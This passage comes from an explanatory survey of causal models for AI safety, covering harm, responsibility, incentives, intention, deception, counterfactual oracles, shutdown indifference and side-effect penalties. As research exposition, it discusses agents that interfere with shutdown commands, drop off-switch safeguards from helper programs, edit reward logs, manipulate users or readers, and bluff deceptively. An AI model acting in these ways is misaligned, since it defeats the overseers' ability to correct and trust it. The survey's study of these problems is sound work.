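The theorem seems slightly too strong as stated. An objective that rewards the default act is factual, and it never leads to strictly harmful acts because the default causes no harm compared with itself. The argument works when the agent must choose among acts other than the default, as it does here. For an agent that maximises the person's own expected utility, the result also applies only to exact ties, because every strictly harmful act has an alternative that is at least as good.

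Penalising expected harm avoids the problem in every environment if the agent has the right causal model. But an agent that learned only from outcome data could not tell the two environments apart, so it would have to get its model from another source.

### An example with drug doses

Richens and colleagues apply their measure to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The default is no drug, and utility is the improvement in symptoms. The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. They report that lowering the dose can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by 2%, or halve expected harm while reducing the average improvement by 0.2%.

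However, the harm is very small to begin with. With the listed parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on a standard symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. A 90% reduction therefore lowers the expected harm by less than a hundredth of a point. The measure also leaves out side effects, which are probably a more important reason to prefer a lower dose.

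The harm figure depends on an assumption that the trials could not test. The model describes how patients' responses vary at each dose, and Richens and colleagues assume it also fully describes how the same patient would have done with and without the drug.

Like the probability of necessity, harm compares two outcomes for the same case, so trials usually can't determine its exact value. In the two-treatment example, survival rates alone are consistent with an expected harm between 0 and 0.2 for either treatment. The values of 0 and 0.1 come from the example's assumptions about how the treatments work.

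The usual reply is to calculate bounds, and Richens and colleagues note that tight upper bounds on harm are available when the model is unknown. Bounds are sometimes enough to tell whether the operator complies with a rule. If the company allows restarts to harm customers on at most 30% of nights, the operator complies, because the range is 18% to 28%. If the limit is 15%, the operator breaks the rule, and if it is 20%, the company can't tell from the trial. A cautious company could use the upper bound, but it would then forbid some harmless acts only because it knew too little about them.

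### Omissions and the choice of baseline

Suppose Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid saying so by treating "Alice keeps the clubs" as the default, which makes the harm zero. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is to hand over the clubs, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who leaves a patient untreated may harm the patient, while a passer-by who does the same only fails to help.

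Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines can still harm a patient, for instance if the recommended drug causes a rare allergic reaction. They object that Richens and colleagues' measure gives zero harm in this case if the recommended treatment is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment.

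That answers the objection, but it means that a harm figure tells us little unless we know its baseline. If the company chooses the operator's maintenance schedule as the default, every scheduled restart causes zero harm, whatever happens to the customers. (An agent that has a baseline in its own objective may also be able to influence it.)

### When another cause was waiting

Now suppose the company has two operators. On a night when the server has the hidden fault and there is no unrelated failure, the first operator restarts it and causes an outage. Otherwise, the second would have restarted it a minute later with the same result. Customers would have been no better off, so compared with leaving the server alone, the first operator caused no harm. Yet in this kind of case, which philosophers call pre-emption, it seems clear that the first operator's restart brought the server down.

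Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along selected causal paths. If we hold the second operator's inaction fixed, there would have been no outage without the first restart, so the direct harm is 1, although the total harm is 0.

Another pair of cases shows that neither kind of harm is always the right one to use. In the first, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from taking $2. In the second, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the thief and total harm for the shooter. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, and the example supports them, because the equations don't determine which kind of harm to use.

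### Actual causation

The law's usual test is whether the outcome would have occurred but for the act. As Hitchcock (2021) notes in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, scholars have known since at least 1925 that this test fails in cases of pre-emption. Joseph Halpern and Pearl have proposed several definitions of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and what caused it, that are meant to do better. Hitchcock explains one of them with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a window. The two operators can take their place. If X₁ and X₂ are the two restarts, then on this night

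X₂ = not X₁

Y = X₁ or X₂

In a later version of the definition, which Beckers and colleagues use, an act is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The act and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, the outcome would have been different if the act had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. The cause contains no unnecessary parts.

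The second operator did not restart the server, so we may hold X₂ at 0. If we then set X₁ to 0, there is no outage, so the first restart is an actual cause.

The answer can depend on how much detail the model includes. Suppose both operators send a restart command, but the first command takes the server down before the second arrives. The equation Y = X₁ or X₂ treats the commands alike, so it cannot show that only the first one caused the outage. We have to add variables for whether each command took the server down:

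D₁ = X₁

D₂ = X₂ and not D₁

Y = D₁ or D₂

If we hold D₂ at its actual value of 0, the outage depends on the first command. No choice of variables to hold at their actual values makes it depend on the second. An investigator therefore needs a log of which command took effect, not just of which ones the operators sent.

Under the later version, if both commands take effect at the same moment, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. The 2001 version, which Hitchcock presents, lets us give other variables hypothetical values within limits, and under it each command is a cause.

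The definition can also give strange results. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a stone and Billy blocks it, so the window stays intact. Similarly, suppose an operator sends a dangerous command, a monitor blocks it and the server stays up. If we add a variable for whether the command is on its way to the server, we can hold it at its actual value of 1 while supposing that the operator never sent the command. The monitor would then not have reacted, and the command, still on its way because we held that variable fixed, would have taken the server down. According to the definition, sending the dangerous command therefore caused the server to stay up.

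Some researchers exclude such far-fetched combinations by ruling out abnormal states, but Hitchcock concludes that no definition so far perfectly matches people's judgments. He suggests that actual causation may be partly subjective, like justice, even though the underlying causal structure is objective. An engineer can use her model to predict the effect of banning restarts without deciding which restart actually caused an outage.

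### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues base their definition of harm on actual causation. An act harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of utility, and if doing the act rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome. The default can depend on custom. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

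In one of their examples, Bob's self-driving car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Bob would need ten seconds to take over, so his car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less seriously than hitting the other car would have. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car, and the default level is 1. If we hold fixed that he did not hit the other car, then had his car not steered into the fence, he would have been unhurt. His car therefore harmed him, though not strictly. With "carry straight on" as the default act, Richens and colleagues' measure gives a total harm of zero and a benefit of 0.5.

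Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add this option, he has suffered strict harm according to Beckers and colleagues. The other measure gives a harm of 0.5 if alerting him is the default act. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree largely about which options the car should have had.

Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition of harm is too broad. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while an officer decides whether to swim out and rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

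The first sharpshooter did not actually fire. If we hold that fixed and suppose the officer attempted the rescue, the soldier survives. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death, and on Beckers and colleagues' definition it harmed the soldier. On Richens and colleagues' measure it did not, because he would have died either way. I think Richens and colleagues' verdict is better here. But holding fixed what actually happened also correctly identified the first operator's restart as a cause of the outage. Both approaches need someone to judge when to hold such facts fixed.

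Measuring harm against a default level of utility can also miss a harm when someone else makes up the loss. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he started with, so if that is the default level, Alice has not harmed him by this measure.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

When many agents contribute to an outcome, a yes-or-no verdict on each is often too crude. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed that an agent's degree of responsibility should be

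1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent's act. If a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each person who voted for it has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. These degrees need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide up damages.

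Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose the operator knows the engineer's probabilities. With probability 0.18, the server has only the hidden fault, and the restart's responsibility for the outage is 1. With probability 0.02, there is also an unrelated failure, which we would have to remove before the outage depended on the restart, so the responsibility is 1/2. In all other cases it is 0. The operator's degree of blame for an outage is therefore 0.18 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.19.

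The operator's degree of blame would be 0.95 if it had first run a test that confirmed the fault, but 0 if it had been sure there was no fault, even if it was fully responsible for the outage. To assign blame to an AI system, an investigator therefore has to find out what the system believed, which its past behaviour may not reveal, or decide what it ought to have known.

### What an agent was able and authorised to do

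An intervention in a causal model can set a variable to a value that no one could have given it. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, July 2026 workshop) gives the example of a person who is supposed to stop an automated system when an alarm sounds. The system leaves too little time to respond, and something bad happens. In the model, we can set "the person stops the system" to true and find that this would have prevented the outcome. But the person could not have done so in time, so an investigator should ask who or what made the response time so short.

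Chakraborty and colleagues keep the causal model's equations and add a list of the variables each agent controls. Each action has a cost and a condition that determines whether the agent can perform it, given its observations, its resources and the rules that apply to it. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if it could have carried out a sequence of actions that would have prevented it. If all of an agent's actions have zero cost and are always available, they reduce to ordinary interventions on the variables it controls.

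They apply this to a system that pauses only if enough designated signers approve. Suppose a pause needs three of five approvals, and nobody approves during an attack. No signer could have prevented the loss alone, but any three could have done so together if the time for approvals had not run out. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each signer has a responsibility of 1/3, because two others would have had to approve before that signer's approval mattered. Chakraborty and colleagues identify the groups that could have acted, but they do not divide responsibility among the members.

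Groups of AI agents raise the same problem. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents coordinated on a shared message board. If the attack would have gone ahead with any one agent removed, then no single agent counts as a cause under the but-for test, although together they carried it out.

An agent may also be able to prevent a loss without having a reason to. In the pause switch example, the signers can see whether there is still time to approve a pause, but not whether an attack is under way. Three of them could have stopped the attack, but none had any sign that they should. The account also treats a missing permission like a missing resource. An operator that noticed the danger but was not authorised to raise an alarm therefore counts as unable to prevent the outage, even if it had the technical means. That may be a fair way to judge the operator, but the investigator should then ask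 why the company gave it so little authority.

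## Incentives and intentions defined by counterfactuals

Harm and responsibility concern acts an agent has already performed, but its designers may also want to know beforehand what its objective gives it reason to do. For instance, they may ask whether a recommender rewarded for clicks would gain by changing its users' opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) answer such questions in *Agent Incentives* with a structural causal influence model, which is a structural causal model where some variables are decisions and others are utilities. The agent maximises the expected total of the utilities. A decision has no equation until the agent chooses a policy, which then serves as the decision's equation.

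The graph of such a model is called a causal influence diagram. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before deciding. Everitt and colleagues' results cover models with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long task.

### Response incentives and fairness

A variable Z has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to Z if, for some value z and some background state u,

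D_z(u) ≠ D(u)

Here D(u) is the agent's decision in background state u, and D_z(u) is the decision it would make in the same state if someone set Z to z. Such an incentive can be desirable. For example, the company wants the AI operator's decisions to respond to a shutdown command.

To find which variables in a diagram can have a response incentive, we first delete the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help the agent, given everything else it observes. A variable can have a response incentive if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from it to the decision.

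Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, but gender does not. The test deletes the arrow from gender and leaves the chain from race through the school to the prediction. The best predictor therefore responds to race, although race is not one of its inputs.

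Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, would call this predictor unfair. On their definition, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. If A is the person's group, X her other observed features and Ŷ the prediction, then for every prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_a=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_a′=y | X=x, A=a)

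Both sides describe the same person, whose background variables we infer from x and a by abduction. The right side changes her group and everything that depends on it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. The university can remove the incentive by hiding the school from the predictor. But the predictor's only input would then be gender, which is uninformative here, so its best policy would be to predict the same grade for everyone.

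Hiding people's group from a predictor doesn't guarantee fair predictions, and can even make them unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from whether drivers have red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges them. Suppose a driver's taste for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is the driver's aggressiveness. An insurer that knows A can subtract it from X and base the price on U alone. The price is then fair, because if the driver had belonged to the other group, X and A would have changed by the same amount and the price would have stayed the same.

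Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, which requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group. They claim that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

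A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair, as a variant of the coin-toss server example shows. Suppose a bank tosses a fair coin U (0 or 1) for each applicant and lends if exactly one of U and the applicant's group A (also 0 or 1) is 1. Half of each group gets a loan, but with the same coin toss, every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

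The bank can check demographic parity from its records, whereas counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. For instance, it is not obvious whether a student of another race would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

### Instrumental control incentives

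An agent has an instrumental control incentive on Z if its decision affects its utility by way of Z. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some decision d such that

E[V_{Z_d} | o] ≠ E[V | o]

where V is the agent's total utility and o is what it has observed. The left side contains a nested counterfactual. Z_d is the value Z would take if the agent decided d, and V_{Z_d} is the utility if Z took that value while the agent otherwise followed its policy. In words, given what the agent has observed, its expected utility would be different if Z alone behaved as though the agent had decided d.

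An agent has a control incentive on a variable Z only if it can affect Z and Z matters to its utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. If the program cannot cause the resignation, it has no control incentive on it.

An instrumental control incentive on Z can exist only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through Z to a utility. Given such a chain, some equations would produce the incentive, but the actual ones may not.

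A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a numerical example of a recommender. The recommender chooses five posts to offer a user one after another, and its utility is the number she clicks on. If she declines a post, she leaves the site. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She clicks on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later panda post.

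| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The recommender maximises clicks by showing pandas. To test for an incentive to control the user's opinions, suppose it showed pandas but her opinions developed as if it had shown cats. Expected clicks would fall from 2.00 to 0.66, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. In the diagram, a path runs from the posts through her opinions to the clicks.

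Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding such a system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The new diagram still has an arrow from the posts to her later opinions, but no arrow from those opinions to the utility, so the incentive disappears. The expected reward is now 0.97 for cats and 0.66 for pandas, so the recommender shows cats.

This works only if the prediction model leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Its designers could train it on users who each saw a single post, but the commenter warns that this would severely limit the training data.

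### Influence without an incentive

The redrawn recommender may still change opinions. If all the available posts change them, it will do so whichever posts it picks.

Correlations can cause a subtler problem. Armstrong and Gorman describe an AI that chooses opponents for players of a mobile game and tries to get the players to buy expensive items. If a new player loses to a skilled opponent with a flashy sword, she overrates the sword and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The company could instead reward the AI for the purchases it would predict from her original ranking of the items.

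But the match may also change what the player knows about the game. Suppose losing to the flashy sword teaches players how to use it, and players prefer to buy swords they know how to use. If the prediction takes this knowledge into account, the AI may choose the same opponent as before and distort the player's ranking just as much, without any incentive to distort it.

The incentive framework's developers agreed in a reply that side effects can still change a variable that has no control incentive, so they added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name. A later version of Carey and colleagues' paper adds an impact incentive, which also covers side effects of optimal behaviour.

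### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea behind the redrawn recommender. The designers first decide which parts of the environment are delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do damage by influencing them deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. They then cut every arrow into the delicate part Z from the agent's acts and from the rest of the environment, from the time of the decision onwards. The agent's utility for an act a becomes

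V_{a, Z_ā}

This is the utility if the agent did a but Z developed as it would have after a default act ā. The designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, predicting how Z usually changes, or assuming that Z stays as it is.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. Under the altered objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

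The method removes a reason to do damage but does not prevent damage. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They show why this is needed with a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The altered objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but the preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when recommendations were random.

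For tasks with more than one step, experiments generally cannot identify the altered utility, because the ordinary part of the environment would have to respond to a when affecting the reward but to ā when affecting Z. Designers can compute the altered utility in a simulator, but for real users they need further assumptions.

### What an agent intends

An incentive describes what an optimal agent could gain, while an intention is a reason why an agent actually chose its act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if some alternative act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

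Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

For a policy π and an alternative π̂, the main condition is

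E_π[V] ≤ E_π̂[V, with the outcomes O as they would be under π]

O can contain several outcomes, since an agent may have several reasons for acting, but it cannot contain unnecessary outcomes. This excludes side effects such as the destroyed car. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must pass the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive.

Like the but-for test, the definition works poorly when another cause would have produced the same outcome. If the first of the company's two operators restarts the server to bring it down, knowing that the second would otherwise do so, then by this definition the first operator does not intentionally cause the outage, though I think most people would say it does.

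Outsiders rarely know an agent's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. The two definitions agree if the agent plays optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

Training does not always produce such an agent, or one that pursues its reward. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been going there to collect the coin. A diagram of the training reward would have shown an incentive to get the coin, but not what the agent had learned to do.

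Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, now several generations old. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. Under this test, the change in advice means the model had intended to get the user medical help.

Another conversation shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it other information.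 Having the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it could partly separate the two effects.

### What counts as deception

In 2023, Ward and co-authors defined deception in terms of intention and belief, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false.

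In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a second agent then decides whether to attack. The second agent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

If the signaller always defends, the other agent does best to attack only when it sees a retreat, so it never attacks. The signaller then averages 2.9. If the signaller retreated whenever it was weak, it would average 2.8. But if it were certain that nobody would attack, retreating when weak would raise its average to 3. When it is weak, it therefore bluffs to prevent an attack, deceiving the other agent about its strength.

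The signaller has observed its own type, but because it defends either way, the definition of belief oddly implies that it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

Sahbane and colleagues made the signaller honest with a path-specific objective that removed its influence on the other agent's decision during training. But this objective also prevents useful communication. In a second game, where the signaller could earn a reward only by influencing the other agent's guess about a number, the signaller learned nothing. Checking each new policy for deception and rejecting the deceptive ones produced honest signallers in both games. The check goes through every possible setting of the game, so it may not be feasible for larger problems.

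### Choosing the diagram

Designers can miss an incentive if they leave a variable out of the diagram. Suppose the company rewards the AI operator for nights without outages, and its designers draw the reward as depending directly on outages. The diagram then shows an incentive to prevent outages. But if the company calculates the reward from a log that the operator can edit, the operator could also gain by deleting entries. The diagram would show this second incentive only if it included the log, with an arrow to it from the operator's decision.

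Even the corrected diagram would not show whether the operator gains more from preventing outages or from deleting entries. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that designers have to know the causal relationships. They add that many of these relationships follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. That helps with the log, since the company decides who can edit it, but much less with how a recommender's posts affect users' opinions.

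## Objectives that refer to what would have happened

The redesigned recommender's goal refers to what users would have clicked on if their opinions had stayed the same. Researchers have proposed similar goals for systems that might manipulate their readers, resist shutdown, or do damage while carrying out a task.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example in which investors and customers react to a forecast of a company's profit. If nobody sees a forecast, the profit is some number b. If the oracle publishes a forecast a, the profit is

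0.7b + 0.6a

Suppose a company's profit would be 6 without a forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the profit is 7.8, so the forecast is wrong by 1.8. If it forecasts 10.5, the profit is exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore do best to forecast 10.5. With a real company, it might do better still by scaring investors away until the company closed, since a profit of zero is easy to predict.

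Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative is the counterfactual oracle. In a small, randomly chosen share of episodes, an automatic system erases the answer before anyone reads it, waits for the actual result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other episodes the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. If F is the quantity in question, the reward is

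1[erased] · S(F, a)

Here S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − a)², meaning its expected value is highest when the forecast a equals the expected value of F. The oracle's best answer is 6, the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer. Despite its name, the oracle answers an interventional question.

The oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, even if some answer would persuade them to release it, because it gets no reward in episodes where anyone reads its answer. But its answers can still change the outcome they predict. When the company publishes the forecast of 6, the profit rises to 7.8 and the forecast looks wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 imaginary companies, and its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

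The automatic scoring must be impossible to manipulate, and the oracle must have no influence over which answers the system erases. With the squared-error score, the oracle gets zero when people read its answer and usually less than zero when the answer is erased, so it would avoid erasure if it could.

### What erasure costs

The oracle learns only from episodes in which its answer is erased. If the system erases 1% of answers, the company has to ask roughly 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Erasing more answers would speed up training but leave more questions unanswered.

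Rare erasure also magnifies mistakes in the reward. If 1% of episodes are erased, there are 99 episodes with a reader for every erased one. If a flaw let the oracle earn 1 point whenever a reader followed its advice, exploiting the flaw could add as much to its total reward as earning 99 points for accuracy in each erased episode.

The company can ask only questions whose answers the system can score after an erasure. It can ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, only if someone will try the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. If the engineer asks whether there will be an outage tonight, the oracle predicts what will happen if she doesn't see its answer. She may be able to use the prediction to prevent an outage, but she can't learn from it whether her response will succeed.

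Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a low-bandwidth oracle for questions about what happens after people act on the answer. The oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and gets its reward after people have acted. If it recommends a research project, the funder can also fund a randomly chosen one and base the reward on how much better the recommended project does. The oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions, but the short list limits how much it can manipulate anyone.

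Using several oracles creates further problems. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first may have anticipated this. Suppose the company keeps asking until it gets an answer it can read, and all the oracles reason alike. Each one earns a reward only if the system erases its answer, and in that case the company will read a later oracle's answer instead. If all of them forecast a, the profit will be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6a, so the only accurate forecast is 10.5, which is again self-fulfilling.

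Low-bandwidth oracles can also work together. If the company splits a question between two of them and can't reward either until it has both halves of the answer, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Both designs therefore need oracles that maximise only the reward for their current episode.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI would normally try to take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion. To make it indifferent, Armstrong changes its utility in the worlds where the explosion happens by subtracting the utility it expects with an explosion and adding the utility it expects without one, given the same history up to that point.

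Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply this idea to a shutdown button. Let V_N be a utility function for the agent's normal work and V_S one that rewards shutting down properly. If the agent does x and nobody presses the button, it gets V_N. If someone presses it, it gets V_S + f(x), where

f(x) = E[V_N | not pressed, x] − E[V_S | pressed, x]

Suppose the company may switch off the AI operator at midnight, and the operator can spend some of its time interfering with the shutdown command. Shutdown itself is worth 0.

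| Act | Value of the night's work if it stays on | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility without compensation | Expected utility with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the command alone | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Interfere with it | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9 |

Without compensation, the operator interferes with the command. When compensation is added, f(x) is 10 if the operator leaves the command alone and 9 if it interferes, so each act is worth the same whether or not the shutdown happens. The operator then has no reason to give up any of its normal work to change the chance of a shutdown. If the company sends the command, f(x) is a constant that the operator can no longer affect, so it acts on V_S and shuts down.

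A fixed reward for shutdown would be simpler but less reliable. A reward of 10 works in the example, but if the night's work became worth 30, the operator would interfere again. If the reward is too high, the operator will try to get itself switched off. With a reward of 20, leaving the command alone is worth 15, while an act that gives up 1 unit of value and raises the chance of shutdown to 0.9 is worth 18.9. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately do something harmful so that people would press the button.

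*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people. The paper argues that the agent's incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. I think this depends on how easily the agent can reach its own switch, because an agent that can't reach it has to get people to press it.

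### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose the operator writes a helper program, and making the helper obey shutdown commands lowers utility by 0.01. If the helper doesn't obey, a shutdown goes very badly and V_S falls from 0 to −1,000. With this safeguard, the operator's expected utility is 9.99. Without it, f(x) rises to 1,010, which offsets the whole loss, and the expected utility is 10. The operator therefore leaves the safeguard out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the reduction in utility and however bad the shutdown.

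This is a serious defect because an agent that writes software may create many such helpers. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as one of the method's goals. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference leads an agent to follow shutdown instructions under certain conditions, but the main condition, that indifference leaves people vigilant and still able to shut down the agent and any helpers, assumes that most of the problem is already solved.

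The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that sets the compensation to the value the agent expects once it has reached a state where someone can press the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding such states.

Soares and colleagues also find that the agent may press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it instead builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility given an unpressed button is then 10, and the agent receives the same amount on average after tails, so it builds the device. For similar reasons, an agent might try to change people who would switch it off after what it considers good news.

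The formula goes wrong because it treats an unpressed button as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this, but leave the details to future work. An interventional average would not be enough. It would set the compensation at 5, the agent's average payoff if nobody could press the button. With the device, the agent would then get 10 after heads and 5 after tails, or 7.5 on average, so it would still build the device. If the compensation is instead what the agent would have got on the same coin toss with the button unpressed, it is 0 after tails. The device is then worth 5 on average, the same as watching, and the agent has no reason to build it.

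This repair needs a causal model that specifies what would have happened in each case, and such a model often can't be derived from data. The repair also doesn't address the helper programs.

### Changing an agent's goal

Designers can also use compensation to give an agent a new goal. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, also from 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands meant for people old enough to drink at a concert, and later works at the bar. The robot earns 1 for serving a customer with a wristband. People check the ages of only 1% of customers, and the robot loses 1 if they find that it got a customer's age wrong. Half of the customers are old enough, and the robot can tell from their appearance two thirds of the time.

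If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it expects about 0.50 per customer. If it gives one to everybody, it expects 0.99, because it can sell more drinks later. To prevent this, the designers can pay a correction C when the robot moves to the bar:

C = (expected future reward under the old goal) − (expected future reward under the new goal)

The correction cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so only its expected losses from mistakes matter at the door. These are 1/300 per customer if it goes by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it goes by appearance. By the time it is at the bar, it has received the correction and pursues the new goal.

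Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction from its own program. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full reward under the new goal, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

Another of their solutions puts a counterfactual into the goal. The robot is rewarded for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change who those people are, so the robot has no incentive to do it. The disadvantage is that staff can no longer use the actual wristbands to control whom the robot serves. If they took a wristband away from an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would still be rewarded for serving her.

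### Penalising changes to the world

An agent can also do damage that its designers never thought to forbid. A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward r for the task:

r − β · d(current state, baseline state)

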